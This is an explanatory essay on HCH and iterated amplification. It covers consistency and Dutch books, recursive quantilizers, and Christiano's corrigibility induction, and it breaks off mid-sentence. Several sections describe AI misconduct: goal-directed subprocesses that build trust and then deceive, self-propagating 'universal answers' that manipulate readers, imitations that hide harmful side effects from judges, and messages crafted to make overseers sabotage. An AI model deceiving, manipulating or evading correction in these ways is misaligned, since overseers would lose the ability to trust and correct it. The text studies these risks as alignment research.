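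Each stage improves Hugh's accuracy, r, only while r is below c/(c + s), where c is the share of wrong replies he corrects and s is the share of right ones he spoils. If c is 40% and s is 5%, the limit is 8/9, or about 89%. If he is right 60% of the time without help, he reaches 73% after one stage and 80% after two, and later stages bring him closer to 89% but never past it. If he started at 95%, every stage would lower his accuracy toward 89%.

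A proof would therefore need a fact about when Hugh alters a reply that holds for replies as good as those near the top of the tree. These replies are the hardest to improve because they contain few mistakes and Hugh could spoil the many answers that are already right. A logical inductor has no such fixed limit on how good its answers can get. If it kept spoiling good answers in a way that an efficient trader could detect and the feedback could confirm, the trader would profit until the pattern disappeared.

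In practice, developers would also have to train a new model at each stage. As a commenter on paulfchristiano's post points out, they would need infinitely many rounds of training to reach the limit of the sequence. The sequence may not have a limit, since some people's answers never converge.

### Consistent answers can be bad ones

If the machine answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p, a person who passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply also answers yes with probability p. With such a person, every value of p from 0 to 1 is consistent with the definition of HCH, so the definition allows a machine that always answers yes and one that always answers no. If the person guesses when they have no help, every later stage repeats that guess.

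By contrast, if the person always reverses the machine's answer, only p = 1/2 is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues reach the same result for a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. Adding stages one at a time never reaches this fixed point, because the answer alternates with each stage. If Hugh says yes without help, H₁ says no, H₂ says yes, and so on.

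In both cases the answer is consistent although nobody has thought about the question. In the case of the person who passes everything on, a little work by each copy removes the ambiguity. If Hugh passes the question on nine times in ten and otherwise thinks it through himself, answering yes with probability q, then the probability p that the machine answers yes satisfies p = 0.9p + 0.1q, which gives p = q. The machine's answer is now exactly as good as Hugh's unaided answer, and producing it takes ten copies on average.

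More worrying fixed points are possible when replies can influence the people who read them. The commenter cousin_it suggested that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its reader into returning the same text. HCH might also be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof, with each copy believing this because the others do. cousin_it asked whether a real system, which would only approximate HCH, would end up at the right fixed point.

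paulfchristiano agreed that the definition allows many solutions when questions can lead back to themselves or go on forever. If there is a bad solution, he wrote, "I think you need to do work to rule it out", and he would not count on a method finding the right one by magic. He did not describe what that work would be.

Reflective oracles don't rule out bad solutions either. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Suppose two copies of Hugh must each choose plan A or plan B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because either copy would get nothing by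 switching alone. Some reflective oracle therefore leads both copies to choose B, even though each makes its best choice given an accurate prediction of the other.

A finite tree in which every question is smaller than the one before has no such ambiguity, because the answers are worked out from the bottom up. It could still spread a universal answer. Suppose every node asks three questions, anyone who reads the universal answer repeats it, and each copy at the bottom has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of producing it. After eight rounds of questions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 copies at the bottom, and the chance that the universal answer reaches the top is 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁶¹, or about 99.9%. Nobody has shown that a text with this power exists, and a weaker one would spread less reliably. But ruling it out would require showing something about how Hugh reads replies, not just proving that the tree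 has only one solution.

### Deliberation against trial and error

Christiano responded to Demski's comparison by distinguishing two ways of improving predictions. People can deliberate, as they do in HCH, or use trial and error, which is how he saw logical induction. He granted that trial and error works eventually. One drawback is that it optimises for an external standard, such as avoiding exploitable prices, which may not be what the person wants.

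He also expected goal-directed traders, which he called "consequentialists", to take over the process. Such a trader could give good answers for years to gain influence, then give a false answer to the one question that matters for its own aims. It would lose money and eventually its influence, so it could only do this a limited number of times. A theorem about the long run still holds if there are a limited number of bad answers, even though a person who acts on one of them may not get another chance.

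Christiano thought deliberation avoids some of this, because the person who starts it also indirectly determines its aim. A strong enough deliberator might prevent ideas from gaining ground merely by being good at spreading. He described the disadvantage of deliberation as "who knows if it works".

Demski accepted that his own description had invited this contrast, but he did not think it was quite right. A logical inductor improves by thinking longer, which is a part of deliberation that HCH lacks. He also doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between the two methods. Comparing hypotheses and using Bayes' law to shift confidence towards those that best predicted the evidence looks like trial and error, but it is plainly part of good deliberation too. The more general way logical inductors revise their beliefs might also be part of it.

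Demski replied mainly by separating the logical induction algorithm from the logical induction criterion. The algorithm runs a great many programs without first identifying which ones it needs, and Demski agreed that it is "pretty unhelpful" as a design for a real system. The criterion applies to any reasoner who revises beliefs over time, and requires only that the revisions not be too exploitable. A reasoner could meet it without making unknown programs compete. Demski added that the criterion provides a setting for proving a version of Christiano's hope that a strong enough deliberator can suppress selection among its internal parts.

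This answers the complaint that trial and error would put dangerous programs in charge, since nobody has to build the algorithm to use the criterion. It does not answer the point about timing, because the criterion constrains a reasoner only in the long run. A reasoner that gave terrible answers for its first million days could still satisfy it. Demski suggested assuming that a person meets the same standard by eventually repairing every inconsistency that an efficient bettor could exploit. Even under that assumption, the long-run guarantee would not cover any HCH small enough to build.

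## A human who notices and repairs inconsistent answers

Demski suggested assuming that a human who deliberates will eventually notice and correct any efficiently computable Dutch book against HCH. This assumption is about what Hugh does, so it does not presuppose that his copies' answers are good.

### Two answers that conflict

Suppose the bridge needs a pier in the river, and let A be the claim that the river bed will carry the pier's weight. In the branch of the tree that estimates costs, a copy of Hugh is asked how likely A is. He thinks about older bridges nearby that still stand, and answers 0.60. In the branch that plans for emergencies, another copy is asked how likely it is that the river bed will not carry the weight. He thinks about silt and floods, and also answers 0.60.

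At these probabilities, HCH should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if A is false. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so he pays out $1.00 and keeps 20 cents whether or not A is true.

Neither copy could have seen the conflict, because neither knew about the other question. The Hugh at the top may miss it too, because he receives a budget for shallow foundations from one branch and advice to insure against collapse from the other, and each looks sensible on its own. The bets are only a way to measure the conflict, but someone who acts on both answers can waste money in much the same way.

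A model trained to imitate people can produce the same pair of answers even if its training succeeds completely. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a model trained on equal amounts of text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose each author writes in his own typical style 60% of the time and in the other's 40%. A perfect predictor then gives the claim 0.60 when the question is in the first author's style, and gives its opposite 0.60 when it is in the second's. The bookmaker again makes 20 cents. More data would not help, because training never compares the model's answers to the same question in two styles. Dragonevskiy grants that the model is making good use of its evidence, since style does indicate who is writing. But a node that asks for advice chooses its wording freely, so the wording is not evidence about the river bed.

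### What the assumption asks of Hugh

A Dutch book against HCH may use any questions HCH would answer, including ones nobody has asked yet. Hugh can't be responsible for all of these, so Demski limits the assumption to books that a program could find efficiently. In logical induction, this means the program's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Dragonevskiy cites the result that checking a set of logically related probabilities for complete consistency is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the set grows. The check becomes manageable if a bettor may combine only a few claims at a time. Bets on two claims expose the conflict about the river bed but would miss others. If exactly one of three contractors will win a job and HCH gives each a probability of 0.50, no two answers conflict,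 but a bookmaker who sells a $1 ticket on each contractor at that price collects $1.50 and pays out $1.00.

A manageable check can still be far too large for people. The ten-level tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, and their answers form about 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If each copy of Hugh compared one pair per second for a day, checking every pair would take all the copies in more than 6,000 trees of this size. A computer could quickly match questions that are exact opposites, but it could miss contradictions when two copies of Hugh word the same claim differently.

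Somebody has to see both answers to notice a conflict. Hugh could routinely ask a second copy for the probability of the opposite claim before he replies. This would catch the conflict about the river bed, but not a conflict between A and a claim that rules A out only after a long argument.

Correcting an answer can also leave the conflict in place. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) imagine a forecaster who gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If the forecaster averages each answer with the answer to its paraphrase, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.1 apart.

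Assuming only that Hugh "eventually" repairs every Dutch book sets no deadline for the repairs and allows new Dutch books to keep appearing. Suppose Hugh repairs every conflict within a day, but a new one appears each morning. A bookmaker who always exploits the newest one makes 20 cents a day forever, even though Hugh eventually repairs every Dutch book. An argument for trust needs the stronger assumption that no efficient betting strategy can keep finding sure profits.

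### A reconstruction of the argument

Demski did not explain how the assumption would lead to trust, so the argument below is a reconstruction and not his own. It needs a series of rounds, because HCH by itself has no later state to trust. In each round, every copy of Hugh starts with the same notes, which list the conflicts from earlier rounds and what he decided about them. HCH answers questions, someone searches the answers for Dutch books, and Hugh updates the notes for the next round. The argument then runs as follows:

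1. By the assumption, no efficient strategy can go on making sure profits against the answers.
2. This includes strategies that place one bet in an early round and another in a later round.
3. Such a strategy can make a sure profit if a round's probability for A differs from the average of the probabilities it expects the next round to give. In late rounds, any such differences that an efficient bettor could find must therefore become small.
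4. Dorst and colleagues showed that a reasoner who is open to no sure loss of this kind totally trusts its next opinions. Late rounds should therefore come close to trusting the rounds after them.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the size of the loss in the third step. If the distance between the current probabilities and the expected later ones is D, a bettor can be sure of taking at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the reasoner's money. If HCH now gives A a probability of 0.50 but expects the next round to give it 0.65 on average, D is 0.15 and the largest guaranteed loss is 13% of HCH's money.

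The second step goes beyond the most natural reading of Demski, since a Dutch book against HCH would normally use answers from one round. The fourth step needs a new proof, because the result by Dorst and colleagues is about exact trust.

A more serious gap is that a reasoner can be wrong every time without ever being open to a Dutch book. Suppose HCH gives each new bridge design a 50% chance of passing its load test, and every design passes. Someone who pays 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 on a pass gains 50 cents each time. This is not a Dutch book, because each design could have failed. HCH might make the same mistake about its own later rounds, always giving a 50% chance that the next round will be more confident in A when it always is. A Hugh who repairs only Dutch books would not have to correct this, but a logical inductor would, because its criterion also rules out betting strategies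 that win without limit while risking only a limited amount. For the self-trust theorem to apply, Hugh would also have to learn from bets that he loses.

The reconstruction also adds a memory and someone to search for conflicts, both of which HCH lacks. The notes can reach the copies as part of each question, but every copy has only a day. At a minute per entry, reading 1,440 entries would take the whole day and leave no time for the question. Somebody therefore has to summarise the notes, and the summary may omit the entry that matters. If copies of Hugh search for conflicts, they may overlook whatever he overlooks. If an outside program does it, whoever controls the program can influence the answers by choosing which conflicts it reports.

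All of this concerns the long run, but near-consistency does have a consequence for reasoning of limited length. Dragonevskiy extends a classical theorem about chains of inference. Suppose Hugh is 99% confident in his starting point and takes ten steps, each of which relies on one further premise that he also gives 99%. If each step departs from perfect consistency by at most 0.002, his confidence in the conclusion must be at least

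0.99 − 10 × (0.01 + 0.002) = 0.87.

An argument about a real tree would need this kind of finite bound. But the bound only limits how much confidence Hugh can lose along the way, and the conclusion may still be false.

### How consistent people and models are

The standard evidence that people give inconsistent answers is a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. Hugh would commit it if he gave a 30% chance that a flood will damage the pier and close the bridge, but only a 20% chance that the bridge will close. A bookmaker could sell him a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if both happen, and buy a ticket from him for 20 cents that pays $1 if the bridge closes. Whenever the first ticket wins, so does the second, so the bookmaker keeps at least 10 cents.

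Recent language models rarely make this mistake. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the conjunction rule on 0% to 10% of English items. They did much worse on items that test whether a probability moves in the right direction as a dose increases, reversing the direction on 28% to 33% of them. Evidently, a reasoner can avoid a well-known error and still make a less familiar one of the same general kind.

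The nodes of HCH answer separately, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested models under similar conditions in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed each model a stock's returns for the past 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. For each stock and day, the model answered 14 such questions with known logical relations, each in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. By this measure, Hugh would lose 10 cents on his answers about the river bed. Among the 15 models, the average loss ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

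Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days made the losses larger, as did telling the model which forecasting procedure to use. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the loss tenfold. Advice in the reconstruction's notes that is meant to make Hugh's copies more consistent could likewise have the opposite effect.

The measured inconsistency also depends on how researchers extract a probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the violation was 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of its first word and 0.122 when they used the number it stated. For Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, it was 0.064. The corresponding figure for the river bed is 0.20.

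More thought might be expected to remove such conflicts. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found no sign of this in seven current models. One of the test questions is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, given reports from several sources. One source, a gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The gazette has a 0.258 chance of being careful, so the overall probability is

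0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each part and for the overall probability in separate calls, then compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its parts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. They used only about 400 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. Potash also put some questions to each model in three wordings. The wording that led to more reasoning did not make the answers more consistent.

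The experiment never showed these models the conflicting answers, so it does not test whether they would notice a conflict if shown one. But it is evidence against the hope that conflicts will disappear if each node just thinks for longer.

### Consistency and accuracy

Inconsistency can at least be a sign of error. Within every model that Potash tested, answers with large gaps had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of consistent answers. Andrews and Sarkar found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less than consistency.

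How useful the warning is depends on the kind of conflict. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters on ten kinds of check, using questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. For a claim with probability p and its opposite with probability q, they measured inconsistency as

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p + q = 1 and about 0.04 for Hugh's two answers of 0.60, which is four times the level that Paleka and colleagues counted as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half of the pairs. On the market questions, forecasters that did worse on the check also tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.60. On the news questions the correlation was −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate. A check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy better, with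 correlations of 0.92 and 0.71.

Even with a reliable warning, Hugh still has to work out how to fix the conflict. He could change his two answers about the river bed in many ways, with different results. The table shows the sum of the squared errors of both answers, so lower is better.

| Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (unrepaired) | 0.60 (unrepaired) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
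| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Only the repair to 0.50 and 0.50 reduces the error in both cases. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier theorem, proves more generally that moving a set of inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent set lowers the total squared error, whatever the truth is. But the gain here is small, and Hugh ends up with no opinion about the river bed. To do better, he has to decide which copy reasoned badly, and he may choose the wrong one. Potash's results show how hard it would be to follow a general rule. When Gemini 3.8 Flash gave badly inconsistent answers, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

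The guarantee also covers only the total across answers, so an individual answer can get worse. If A is true, moving its probability from 0.60 to 0.50 makes that answer worse, and all the improvement is in the answer about not-A. This may help explain the results of a program that Paleka and colleagues built to repair a model's forecasts. For each question, the program asked GPT-4o mini some logically related questions, adjusted the answers to make them consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

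A reasoner can also become consistent by giving uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that looked for sure profits, which cut their losses on claims and their opposites about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended in uninformative answers. This stopped when he added a second training signal that tied the model's confidence to how often it was right. In a larger model, he found that some of the apparent consistency came from near-total confidence in most answers.

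Hugh would need a similar signal from outside the tree. Load tests can provide one for bridges, but a signal about policy advice may arrive too late or not at all, and repairing Dutch books can't replace it.

### Letting the process learn

Demski later worked on processes that can learn from correction. In the discussion of his late 2020 post *Learning Normativity*, he said that if people noticed systematic flaws in how HCH reasons, they would have no systematic way to correct them. A commenter thought that HCH could correct itself if the tree were deep enough and each human had enough time, but added that this view might be confused.

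*Learning Normativity* asks for a system that learns what people think it should do, even though no single piece of their feedback is fully reliable. Demski compares this to learning a language. Nearly all children learn to speak correctly, although they hear plenty of mistakes and nobody can state all the rules.

The system should accept feedback at every level. People could tell Hugh that his answer about the river bed was wrong, that he shouldn't judge foundations by the bridges that happen to survive, or that he has a poor way of deciding which habits to trust. They can comment on only a few levels, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. Feedback must also reach every part of the process, including any part that supervises the rest, because mistakes in a part that nobody can correct are permanent.

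In a later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains why there is no ready-made theory of this kind of learning. Standard theories guarantee that a learner's predictions improve as it receives data, but they give no such guarantee when people criticise its hypotheses directly. If hypotheses can also judge one another, the system's trust in a hypothesis may depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. A 2021 review by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman adds that different processes that examine themselves may not reach the same conclusions. The reviewers found none of Demski's ways of ending the regress satisfying, though they did not expect a research agenda to have solved the problem.

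Demski's first design used quantilizers. A quantilizer takes a range of options known to be fairly safe, ranks them by some measure of value, and picks at random from the top few per cent. This limits the risk if the measure is wrong. If one option in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the chance of picking a catastrophic option is at most one in 10,000. In the recursive version, each option is a system that can propose a safe range and a measure of value for the next stage. The stages continue until another one would change nothing.

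By his own account, this design failed two of his criteria. It could not reinterpret feedback it had already received. It was also vulnerable at the first stage, where harmful systems could choose harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, so later criticism of such systems would have no effect.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a revised model, which Demski calls closer to HCH and iterated amplification. Each option is now a system that answers questions, including questions about how to judge other such systems. People supply the first safe range and the first measure of value. At later stages, one system supplies the range and a second, independently drawn system supplies the measure, so no system judges itself. As in iterated amplification, developers train a fast approximation after each stage.

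The main difference from HCH is that a human no longer decides at every stage how to use the help available. Some readers asked whether the whole scheme could be given as advice to the human in HCH. Demski thought not, because every step in a safe HCH must be one a human can follow. His scheme could adopt unfamiliar ways of reasoning if they counted as improvements by the standards of earlier stages, which start from human standards.

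The new design also has the memory that HCH lacks. All human feedback goes into one pool, which the first stage takes literally and later stages interpret with more care. A commenter worried that early feedback might lock in a bad interpretation. Demski replied that the process would ideally restart whenever people added feedback, so that all of it counted from the first stage, but he admitted that this would be impractical.

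He also listed problems that made him doubt whether quantilizers were the right starting point. The limit on risk gets weaker with each stage. If every stage multiplies the risk by up to 100, a limit of one in 10,000 after the first stage becomes one in 100 after the second and disappears after the third. One badly chosen measure of value can also spoil every later stage. A commenter on the post suggested requiring each stage to halve the risk of catastrophe. The total risk would then stay below twice the first stage's risk, but only if each system correctly estimated the risk of the next, and one bad estimate could itself be catastrophic.

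Another problem affects the reconstructed argument directly. Each stage must rebuild its picture of good reasoning from the previous stage's principles, and Demski saw no guarantee that this process would avoid Dutch books across stages.

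## Good intentions preserved from one step to the next

Christiano's own argument for iterated amplification is about intentions, and it does not require consistent answers. If Hugh is trying to help the person who asks him a question, and every step of the procedure preserves that intention, then the systems that later steps produce will be trying to help as well. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano called a system intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". Such a system can still make honest mistakes, so even a successful argument would rule out only sabotage and manipulation.

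### An induction over rounds of training

In 2014 Christiano imagined Hugh supervising an AI assistant, Arthur, by rating the actions it proposes. Hugh can supervise an assistant slightly more capable than himself if he has a long time to think about each action. He can also ask copies of Arthur to help him rate the actions. As Arthur improves, Hugh gets better help and can supervise a more capable Arthur.

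This explains how supervision might keep up with the assistant, but not why the assistant should go on meaning well. Christiano addressed that in 2017. He first argued that the procedure would keep producing "benign" systems, which act in line with their overseer's preferences. A few months later he wrote that he should have argued for corrigibility instead. In his broad sense of the word, a corrigible system is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct its mistakes. With that change, the argument runs as follows:

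1. Hugh, working alone, is corrigible.
2. If a model is corrigible, then Hugh and the copies of it that he consults are corrigible as a team.
3. If Hugh is corrigible, alone or with his team, then so is a model that developers train on his answers or ratings.
4. Therefore the model is corrigible after every round.

HCH involves no training, so the HCH version of the argument needs only the premises about Hugh alone and about the team. If H₀ (Hugh without help) is corrigible, and each Hₙ₊₁ is corrigible whenever Hₙ is, then every level is corrigible. The argument depends mostly on the premise about the team, which is also harder to check because it concerns how a whole group behaves rather than what one person does at a node.

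Christiano had not formalised the argument and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely. He gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually working for the kind of training he was considering.

One gap is that small risks can grow from round to round, as they do in Demski's recursive quantilizers. If Hugh consults 1,000 copies of the model and one treacherous reply is enough to corrupt his answer, each round can make failure about 1,000 times as likely. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise about the team, namely that it is less likely to fail than the model Hugh consults.

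Christiano calls this problem reliability amplification. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and asks how to combine copies of himself into a group that fails this way on only one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible, because a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one copy with the urge at a time, though this works only if the copies fail independently.

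Developers might also prefer to train a single model continuously instead of in separate rounds. That would be more efficient, but the model would then help Hugh set its own rewards. If it learned to manipulate him, he could end up rewarding further manipulation. To prevent this, Hugh would sometimes have to work without the model or consult an older version of it.

### Why corrigibility and not the right values

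Christiano chose to preserve corrigibility, rather than something more ambitious such as having the same values as Hugh, because he expects a corrigible system to help correct its own defects. A system usually has reason to build successors that share its preferences, including any it has picked up by mistake. A corrigible system would instead build successors that share Hugh's preferences. Even a rough model of those preferences would include Hugh's wish for the next system to model them more accurately.

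Suppose each round of training distorts the model's picture of what Hugh wants by one unit. If every model passes its picture on unchanged, the distortions can add up to 20 units after 20 rounds. If each model also helps Hugh remove half of the distortion it inherited, the total after each round is half the previous total plus one, so it never reaches two units.

This works only while the model is corrigible enough to help. If one round adds ten units of error and a model that far off resists correction, the process does not recover. Christiano compares the situation to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam. Small missteps lead back to the path, so developers can concentrate on preventing large ones.

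A system that obeys Hugh only because obedience serves its own long-term values has no such protection. If its values differ slightly from his, it may come to see him as an obstacle. Christiano wants a system that switches off simply because Hugh would prefer it to. He thinks this is relatively easy to learn, since predicting that a person wants the off switch to work and does not want to be lied to doesn't require a detailed model of their values.

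Critics have questioned whether the correction would work. One conceded that the case would be convincing if developers had a perfect "corrigibility-meter" and could make every lapse less likely in future. But they have no such meter, and some lapses concern motives, which are hard to observe. A model whose willingness to accept correction is slightly defective may not help anyone find that defect. Another reader asked for a proof that a series of steps cannot lead to a catastrophe if Hugh prefers each step when he comes to it. Christiano himself granted that a small change to a mind could take it out of the ravine, and that developers would have to design systems to make such changes unlikely.

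Eliezer Yudkowsky also worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it applies the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replied that he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than be an explicit principle it consults, because people will have supervised the individual steps.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, agrees that nearly corrigible systems would tend to help people make them more corrigible. But he does not expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, nobody had followed up his proposal with benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested it.

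### Well-meaning parts and a harmful whole

Yudkowsky attacked the premise about the team in an exchange with Christiano in 2018. He took it as obvious that good parts do not always make a good whole, and thought Christiano would agree. He drew a comparison with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols to produce sensible replies in Chinese. The person's kindness has no effect on the replies, because the person does not understand them. Yudkowsky added that someone in this position could not even express a preference about what to order in a restaurant.

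A tree of people who each work for a day may be similar. Yudkowsky imagined workers who start with arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. The only way he could see was for them to carry out the steps of a program they did not understand. Their good intentions would not affect the program's goals, even if they were free to depart from its rules, because they could not tell whether it was using the method for good or evil.

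Christiano replied that he was not arguing that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He wrote that "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that people with good intentions could together carry out harmful optimisation. He thought that whether a tree can become more capable without this depends on how far people can divide intellectual work, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

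This reply makes the premise more plausible by adding a condition. The team is corrigible if its members are corrigible and the way they work together does no harmful optimisation. Hugh then has to recognise harmful optimisation from only a fragment of it.

The following example shows how difficult that can be. A city engineer asks HCH for a one-page briefing to help her decide whether to open a new bridge. The Hugh at the top wants to be useful, so he asks what she wants and which briefing would best achieve it. Other copies divide up the work:

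| Task the copy receives | Reply |
|---|---|
| Find out what the engineer hopes for | She hopes to open the bridge by June |
| Write one draft with every section and one without the section on floods | Two clear drafts with no false statements |
| Estimate how likely she is to open the bridge after reading the full draft | 60% |
| Estimate how likely she is to open it after reading the shorter draft | 90% |
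| Report which draft has the higher number | The shorter draft |

The Hugh at the top receives an accurate, readable page and passes it on. The engineer opens the bridge without learning that floods could undermine it. Every copy was honest and did what its task required, but together they chose the briefing most likely to get her to open the bridge. Any one of them might have objected if it had seen the whole plan, but each saw little to object to in its own task, since writers often compare a longer draft with a shorter one.

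Readers may suspect that Yudkowsky's comparison is persuasive because real bureaucracies often do harm that no employee intended. One commenter on a related post doubted that such intuitions apply to HCH. Real employees have different interests and organisations have to limit their staff, whereas HCH consists of copies of one person and can add coordinators very easily. These differences do not help in the briefing example, where all the copies already had the same aim. An extra coordinator would help only by reading the whole plan and recognising what was wrong with it.

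### How goals can arise inside the tree

The briefing example follows a pattern that Christiano describes in *Universality and security amplification*. A group asks what the user wants, receives a representation of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions are innocent, but someone who acts on the second answer is pursuing the group's estimate of the user's values, whether or not the user would approve of the means. If the estimate is wrong, that person may treat any attempt by the user to correct the plan as an obstacle.

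Hugh could have avoided this by asking which briefing would leave the engineer best informed. But to choose that question, he has to know why the other one is dangerous. Christiano concedes that this requires the human to do "something other than just 'being sensible'". He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it today, but he expects success mainly if researchers first work out which kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible. Assuming that Hugh is corrigible therefore means assuming he has knowledge that nobody yet has.

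Goals can also arise without anyone asking for them. In strong HCH, copies can share a memory. Suppose this memory holds two explanations of how river beds behave, one more accurate and the other more persuasive, and at first only 1% of copies use the persuasive one. If each of those copies persuades 1.5 times as many later copies to use its explanation as a copy using the other does, the persuasive explanation's share grows to 37% after ten rounds, even though nobody has chosen it for its accuracy.

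More elaborate patterns of thought could spread in the same way. Christiano worries that some might become powerful "consequentialists", patterns that pursue goals of their own, like the goal-directed traders he feared in logical induction. He thinks researchers can probably solve this problem by making groups, as well as individuals, more reliable and harder to mislead. But he finds the situation complicated and confusing, and says researchers lack tools for analysing it.

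### What an imitation may carry with it

The premise about training raises a different problem. Yudkowsky found Christiano's use of imitation promising, because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, whereas a system that learns to win a person's approval might do so by manipulating them. But he thought it would be harder for an AI to imitate a person perfectly than to surpass them. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pen and paper. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would therefore have to be extremely powerful, and developers would first need some other way to make it safe.

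If the imitation is imperfect, what matters is how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky was not much troubled by an imitation that is just like Christiano but slightly less intelligent. He was more concerned about one that merely convinces human judges, because it could contain anything those judges fail to notice. He compared it to asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals.

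Yudkowsky also estimated how many human answers it would take to detect a dishonest imitation. Suppose a model predicts people's answers almost perfectly but gives harmful messages a probability of one in a million. Each real answer developers collect is only about one part in a million less likely under this model than under an honest one. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest model, developers would need about seven million answers. If each answer takes a person a day, that is about 19,000 years of work. A ten-level tree built from the dishonest model, with its 1.1 billion nodes, would produce about 1,100 harmful messages.

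Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, developers would need only a small fixed number of answers for each bad model. He considered this a tricky mathematical problem, but not among the most worrying ones. He also agreed that perfect imitation is implausible, but said that his plan does not rely on it, because the models may make many mistakes as long as they do no harmful optimisation.

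To make sure of that, he wants a more capable overseer, such as Hugh with his assistants, to examine the model's internal workings for hidden side effects. Developers would also search for situations where the model would behave especially badly. Christiano said that both problems were hard and that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

The search for bad situations is difficult because trained models often fail on inputs designed to make them fail. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine learning systems were then vulnerable to such attacks, and that this posed serious problems for existing alignment proposals. The premise about training therefore holds, at best, for a limited range of inputs. Even a model that imitated Hugh perfectly would inherit his weaknesses.

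### Messages that mislead the human

Some messages might make every copy of Hugh misbehave. Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it causes an agent to stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. For example, a clever argument might persuade Hugh to sabotage the group. An argument that persuades one copy would persuade every other copy that reads it, so adding copies does not help.

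His proposed remedy, security amplification, combines the copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Suppose Hugh misbehaves whenever he reads a certain phrase, and nobody knows which one. In a procedure called meta-execution, no copy reads the whole message. The copy responsible for a sentence receives only a pointer to it and asks other copies, who have each seen a single word, about its structure and meaning. The copies also vary their wording at random, so that an outsider cannot easily get them to write the phrase to one another. Instead of just sending the phrase, an attacker has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce it themselves.

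To reason about this more generally, Christiano measures how complicated a question is by how rarely it would come up. Let μ(Q) be the probability that Hugh would produce Q if someone asked him for a random question. Its complexity, in bits, is

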